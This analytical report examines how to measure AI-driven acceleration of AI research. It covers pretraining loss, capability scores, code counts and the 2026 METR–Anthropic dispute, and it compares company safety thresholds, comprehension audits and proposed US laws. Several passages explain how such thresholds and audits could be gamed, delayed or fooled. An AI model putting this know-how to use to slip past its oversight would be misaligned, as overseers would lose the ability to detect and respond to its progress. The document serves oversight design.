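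Some evidence suggests that the earlier rate was low. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ordinary human research it had accumulated, and then used its larger supply of compute in several steps. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Large runs usually take three to four months, so the schedule is possible.

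gw does not claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It predicts that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas a lasting speedup from AI predicts further rapid gains. A rough average gives a sense of how much the backlog could explain. If the old rate applied from November 2022 and the new one for eight months, loss fell by about 0.045 a year over the whole period. This is only twice the old rate.

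The main obstacle to testing these explanations is the missing data on training compute for the 13 models, without which nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether loss fell because of larger runs or better methods. With those data, outsiders could draw a scaling curve for the older models and measure how far the new ones fall below it. Larger runs alone would keep the new models on the curve, so a gap would suggest better methods. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's research records to learn whether people or AI found those methods.

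Because the test sample is OpenAI's own code, a model trained on more code like it should predict it better, even if the model is no better at anything else. OpenAI may have increased the share of code in its training data, or included more code that its own agents wrote. If the hidden sample contains work by earlier OpenAI models, newer models might also predict it unusually well. One advantage of testing on company code is that private code is less likely than public text to appear in the training data by accident.

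In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) avoided using loss on a fixed dataset for this reason. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If data matter as much at OpenAI, a large part of its progress may come from better data, whose effect loss on a single test sample can mismeasure. Loss on several samples, such as OpenAI's code, outside code, scientific papers and ordinary prose, would show how widely the gain extends.

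Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, one of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. The 22-point difference, much of it from reinforcement learning, is larger than the gap between the two models that Epoch uses to set its scale.

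Because loss does not measure reinforcement learning, it can help identify what caused an acceleration. OpenAI's capability trend became steeper in 2024 while its loss kept falling slowly until 2026, as one would expect if reasoning training caused the first acceleration. The faster fall in loss since February 2026 needs another explanation. It also weakens Grendel1209's argument, since OpenAI's pretraining clearly sped up in 2026, whatever the cause. For Anthropic, a bend in the loss curve at the same time as the bend in AECI would be evidence against nostalgebraist's account, while a steady curve would support it.

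### How late these measures move

A company can measure a capability score only after it has found an improvement, tested it and trained a model with it. It can measure loss somewhat earlier, when pretraining ends, and can predict loss from smaller runs. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which could have given still earlier warning, but Anthropic redacted the details.

It takes several more months to distinguish a faster trend from one unusually good model. Suppose progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year and each score has a standard error of 3 points. New models would score two standard errors above the old trend only after about five months. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the errors may grow.

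METR dates Anthropic's faster pace from October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. An assessor with continuous access could detect such a change sooner, but the delay would still be harmful. If training takes four months and detection another five, a company that has doubled its pace will have made what used to be 18 months of progress by the time its scores clearly show the change.

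## Which outputs could anchor a safety threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. These thresholds depend on the pace of progress or on what a model can do for researchers, and none relies on a count of code, experiments or papers. The consequences of meeting them differ greatly.

### The thresholds in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company can meet its threshold for automated R&D in two ways. One is to have a model that could stand in for all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace, which has four conditions:

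- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline.
- The new pace is double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Progress seems likely to speed up further if the trend continues.

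The table sets this beside the other two companies' thresholds, using the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework:

| Threshold | Condition | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D | Pace of progress doubles, or a model could replace all research staff | Security, monitoring and alignment work, with progress described in risk reports |
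| OpenAI, High | Same impact as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | High security |
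| Google DeepMind, automation | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still higher security |

Each company decides whether it has met its own condition. Anthropic publishes its reasoning and has outside reviewers comment on it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises the leadership, which makes the decision. Google gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders would find it hard to dispute the company's recent finding that AI had not significantly accelerated its research.

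OpenAI's Critical level sets a high numerical threshold, a fivefold pace of progress. A company making four years of progress in one would still fall short. OpenAI might reach that level earlier by meeting the other condition, a superhuman research agent, but it has no separate level for a pace that has only doubled.

Anthropic sets a lower number and plans a milder response. It plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for threats from staff and from AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment. None of this would slow development by itself. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry, but Zinner quotes it as saying that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Some of the planned work does not depend on reaching the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap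 Updates*, the company finished one related goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October.

### August to November 2026

Anthropic's threshold had its first serious test with the company's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026 according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for automating AI R&D, so the company had revised it since its previous report.

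| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic says publicly that AI has accelerated its research by less than a factor of 2 |
| 22 September | METR publishes a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns in a securities filing that it may notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened to it once, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
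| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic says that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but calls this uncertain |
| 10 November | It says in another filing that it has met the threshold |

METR (2026) stated that its September evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, so it could not have settled the matter. METR had ten business days of access and looked for dramatic acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5× or more.

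Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, though they look contradictory, because the first concerns one model and the second where Anthropic expects its research to go. The company based its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expects or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

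Much of the disagreement came from choices that people usually leave to a footnote, the simplest of which is rounding. METR derived a figure of 1.97× from Anthropic's private report. At that rate, a year brings about 11 days less progress than a doubling would, and no available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

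The baseline matters more. Suppose Anthropic's capability score rose by 15 points a year in METR's baseline period and by 28.5 points a year since, which gives METR's main estimate of 1.9×. Other baselines would change the answer:

| Baseline | Earlier points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's average, March 2024 to October 2025 | 15 | 1.9× |
| The same average, if AI had already added 10% to it | 13.6 | 2.1× |
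| A faster stretch within the same period | 18 | 1.6× |
| The trend for all developers | 20.4 | 1.4× |

The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. Excluding AI's early contribution lowers this baseline, while choosing the fastest stretch raises it. Anthropic would also have to decide how long a pace must last to count as sustained. If the period is short enough, one unusually good model could raise the baseline so much that almost nothing would count as a doubling.

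The averaging window has a similar effect. If dprkay's guess about 2026 means nine months at 1.5× and three at 2×, the year averages about 1.6×, so the doubling appears in the latest quarter but not in the yearly figure. Anthropic's policy also covers a doubling that the company expects, which allows a third window, the coming year. The company used that window in November, and a backward-looking one might have delayed the determination by many months.

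The dispute about causes had limited influence on the answer because Anthropic only has to find it plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of 80% clearly meets that standard, and even Tadepalli's 44% arguably does.

METR and Anthropic also applied different standards of proof. METR wrote that a crossing by 15 July was "plausible", although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not happened. Anthropic was less definite in private than in public. The two organisations could therefore look at the same data, hold similar beliefs and publish conclusions that sounded opposed.

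### A code trigger worked through

A count of code would avoid some of these arguments, since a company can take it directly from its own repositories. But it is hard to choose what count should trigger action.

With constant compute, Greenblatt's formula requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5× to make research twice as fast. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, uplift equals the rise in code raised to the power β, the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Turning this around gives:

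code trigger = (required uplift)^(1/β) × verbosity factor

The verbosity factor is 1 if AI writes as concisely as people do. METR's 2025 trial suggests 1.83. The lower two rows use the uplift of 5.3× that Greenblatt's formula requires when part of AI progress comes from larger training runs:

| Assumptions | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift of 3.5×, no extra verbosity | 6× | 12× | 67× |
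| Uplift of 3.5×, verbosity of 1.83 | 11× | 23× | 122× |
| Uplift of 5.3×, no extra verbosity | 11× | 28× | 258× |
| Uplift of 5.3×, verbosity of 1.83 | 20× | 51× | about 470× |

The trigger also depends on how easily extra code can replace other work. With β at 0.5 and no extra verbosity, lowering Kwa's elasticity from 2 to 0.5 raises the trigger from about 10× to 29×.

For a company whose code output per person grows as fast as Anthropic's, these differences can shift a trigger's date by almost two years. Anthropic's code per person rose from 5.8 to 8 times the old level between the first and second quarters of 2026, an increase of 38%. If that growth continued, a trigger at 6× would have gone off in spring 2026, one at 12× around September, one at 23× in early 2027 and one at 67× around the start of 2028. All four levels represent the same doubling of research speed.

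Anthropic could narrow the range by measuring β from old calendars and logs. But it would then have to set the trigger using a model of research that may be wrong, and developers who knew the limit could change how they write or store code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent described the general problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk people worry about.

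### The five tests applied

The table rates how well each output could serve as the basis for a threshold. The ratings are judgements and assume that crossing the threshold has real downsides for a company.

| Output | Tracks AI progress | Separates AI's contribution | Changes early | Hard to game | Outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
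| Share of code written by AI | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Experiments and ablations | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Published papers | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Good |
| Famous open problems solved | Poor | Good | Fair | Good | Good |
| Leaderboard records | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Delegated tasks finished | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | Poor |
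| Timed trials on fixed tasks | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Capability index | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Pretraining loss | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Compute multipliers confirmed at full scale | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |

No output both tracks progress well and changes early. The measures rated good for tracking progress depend on finished models or full-scale tests, which necessarily come late. The earliest measures describe what people and agents are doing, which may not lead to better models.

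Famous open problems rate well on three tests because the problems are public, computers can check many of the proofs, and it is usually clear whether AI did the work. They rate poorly on the first test because a proof in number theory doesn't improve the next model. A surge in such proofs is strong evidence about what AI can do, but a regulator who wants to know the pace of AI R&D needs a measure more directly tied to that R&D.

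A capability index gets only a fair rating for outside checks because outsiders can recompute scores for public models but not for internal ones, and part of METR's evidence came from internal models. It also gets only a fair rating for resistance to gaming. A company can't easily fake a high score on an index run by someone else, but it can keep its score low by holding back its best model or leaving known weaknesses unfixed until after a test.

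Timed trials, like METR's pilot with newer and older agents, are the best option overall. A company can run one as soon as a model is available internally, and an outsider can supervise it. The pilot's weakness is that it used only one task. A threshold would need a varied set of tasks that the company had not seen in advance, and researchers willing to work without the best tools.

### A single outcome trigger

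Anthropic's rule is close to a single trigger based on the pace of progress, which is the outcome that matters. Such a rule is easy to justify to the public, and a company can't set it off by writing padded code. But estimates of that pace are noisy, so someone must decide how to treat the margin of error.

METR's confidence interval of 1.5× to 2.8× corresponds to a standard error of roughly 16%. Suppose later estimates are about as precise. The table shows how often each of three rules would sound the alarm, depending on the true pace:

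| Rule | Estimate needed | True pace 1.3× | True pace 1.7× | True pace 2.3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole interval lies above 2 | 2.73× | under 1% | under 1% | 14% |
| The best estimate is at least 2 | 2× | under 1% | 15% | 81% |
| The interval includes 2 or lies above it | 1.46× | 23% | 83% | over 99% |

A company that waits for near certainty will usually miss a real doubling. METR's 1.9× would trigger only the last rule. The true error rates are higher, because these figures leave out the uncertainty from METR's choice of method.

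Which rule is best depends on what an error costs. If F is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of failing to act in time, it makes sense to act when the probability of a real crossing exceeds:

F ÷ (F + L)

If missing a real crossing would be four times as bad as a false alarm, that probability is 20%. How much proof a company should demand therefore depends on what the threshold triggers. Better records of what AI agents do inside a company would be useful even if progress had sped up by only 1.5×, so a false alarm would waste little. A mistaken halt to development, as at OpenAI's Critical level, would harm a company far more. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before a halt, though missing a real crossing could also be far worse in that case.

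After a false alarm, in which a company announces that it has crossed a threshold and little happens, staff and regulators may also take the next announcement less seriously. This could already be a problem with a threshold that mostly triggers work the company had planned anyway.

If a safety threshold triggers late, harm can occur before anyone responds. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. The expectation clause is one remedy, since it lets a company act before the scores arrive. But a forecast gives a company more discretion than a measurement does, and forecasts of progress have missed by wide margins. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026.

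### An early alarm confirmed by outcomes

Another design uses early measures to start an investigation and later ones to decide how to respond to the findings. A company would set trigger values in advance for several of the activity and task measures it already tracks. If two of them crossed their trigger values, outside assessors would get access within weeks, and the company would begin easy precautions such as fuller logging. More burdensome precautions would depend on the assessors' estimate of the pace of research progress.

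Code counts are good enough for this purpose because a false alarm would lead only to a closer look. Anthropic's code per person passed five times its old level in the first quarter of 2026. If that had triggered an assessment at the end of March, and the assessment had taken as long as METR's did, the results would have arrived in late June instead of early November. This example relies on hindsight, since nobody had chosen the fivefold level beforehand. The earlier assessment would also have had fewer models to compare, so its estimate would have been less precise.

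Requiring a second measurement to confirm the first reduces false alarms but also misses some real accelerations. Suppose the early alarm goes off in 90% of real accelerations and 30% of ordinary years, while the outcome measure shows an acceleration in 80% of real cases and 10% of ordinary years. If their errors are independent, requiring both would detect 72% of real accelerations and give a false alarm in 3% of ordinary years. In practice the errors would overlap because, for instance, faster growth in compute would raise both the number of experiments and the capability scores.

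The designers would also have to say in advance what happens if the second measurement is inconclusive. This is the most likely result, given that neither 1.3× nor 3× would have surprised METR. If the company has to act only after confirmation, it can carry on while the result is uncertain. If precautions tighten after six months unless the assessors can rule out a doubling, the company has a reason to produce better evidence. The second default seems better, since the company holds nearly all the data.

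In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR called for earlier evidence, a request that fits this design. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish many measures of how much AI contributes to their research, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed levels at which these measures would trigger limits. They raise the same objection to Chan and colleagues' metrics, since a company can track them all without knowing which values indicate too much risk.

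### Gates on human understanding

Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting automated research based on whether people still understand it. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, a new dataset or a finished experiment. The people responsible then explain it in a meeting without AI help, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis.

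The required depth varies with the subject:

| Aspect of the work | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, how the implementation behaves, and how the work was done | Thorough |
| Main findings and the analysis behind them | Good familiarity |
| Why the model behaves as it does internally | No more than is usual in the field |

Somebody on the team must understand each key aspect, but no one person has to understand them all. If the team fails to meet this requirement, it must stop developing that contribution, and any release that depends on it, until it fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release, must withdraw affected releases and must add safeguards.

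The audit defines a unit of work by its purpose and effect, so one unit may cover hundreds of code changes or agent runs. This removes an incentive that distorts code counts, because a team gains nothing by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing terser code.

Auditors would check only a sample. If a tenth of a unit's contributions are poorly understood, 20 random audits have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A single failure is weak evidence about the whole unit, because a unit that understands 95% of its work still has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten audits. If auditors flagged only units that failed at least three of ten, they would flag that unit about 1% of the time and a unit that understands 70% of its work 62% of the time. The three-in-ten rule is an illustration, and the odds would differ if auditors deliberately chose the most important work.

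There is some evidence that human oversight of code is weakening, a problem audits could address. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human review comments per line fell. They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without AI. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Review comments are a rough measure of oversight, since a good automated check can make some of them unnecessary. But researchers who no longer read the code will struggle to notice if the check tests the wrong thing.

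Audits need no baseline, averaging window or estimate of AI's share, so they would avoid the disputes of August to November. They can also stop a particular piece of work before it enters a main training run, and they address the oversight gap.

However, they don't limit pace. A company whose staff understood everything could triple its speed and pass every audit, while a slow company could fail because its documentation is poor. The proposal therefore complements a threshold on progress. It would slow a company only where agents produce research faster than people can absorb it. This may become common. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it.

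The grades also depend on the auditor's judgement. A team could have an agent prepare a clear briefing the night before and recite it. Follow-up questions would expose some of this, but asking good ones about frontier training methods probably requires recent experience at a similar company, which few people have. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to improve habits as well as catch failures, because earlier experiments found that people check automated work more carefully when they feel accountable for the result.

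Other proposals would restrict inputs directly, by capping the compute for capabilities research or requiring a delay before a company may use a new model in its own R&D. These rules don't depend on measuring output, but it is hard to verify where compute goes and which models agents are using.

### Redaction and incentives

All of these designs need someone outside the company to see the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that METR noted Anthropic's redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

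That concern is legitimate, and it makes the expectation clause especially hard to check, because the redactions included forecasts for future models. A company could reduce the problem by giving sealed forecasts to an outside assessor, who would publish their accuracy a year later. It could also disclose the ratio of the new pace to the old one, along with the baseline and window, without revealing its methods. News coverage will simplify the result anyway. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That fairly summarizes METR's central estimate but omits the range.

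Companies can also have incentives to disclose that they have crossed a threshold. A company preparing to sell shares may gain from appearing to improve quickly, and it takes a legal risk if it leaves a material fact out of a filing. Anthropic made its clearest statements about its threshold in securities filings, and it said that it had met the threshold two weeks after the first filing. If crossing came to have serious consequences for the company, its incentives would shift towards finding reasons to delay the announcement. It could delay without falsifying anything by choosing a faster baseline or a longer window. Fixing both in advance, and having someone else apply them, would remove most of that freedom.

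US law does not yet require this. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), describes three major proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what they would add:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
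- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would come late for automated R&D, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Evaluators inside companies could see the internal models and the redacted data. A limit on capability growth would come closest to a threshold on pace, but the regulator would have to settle the questions about baseline, time window and measurement error on which METR and Anthropic disagreed. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and a company moving at twice its old pace would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in three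 years.
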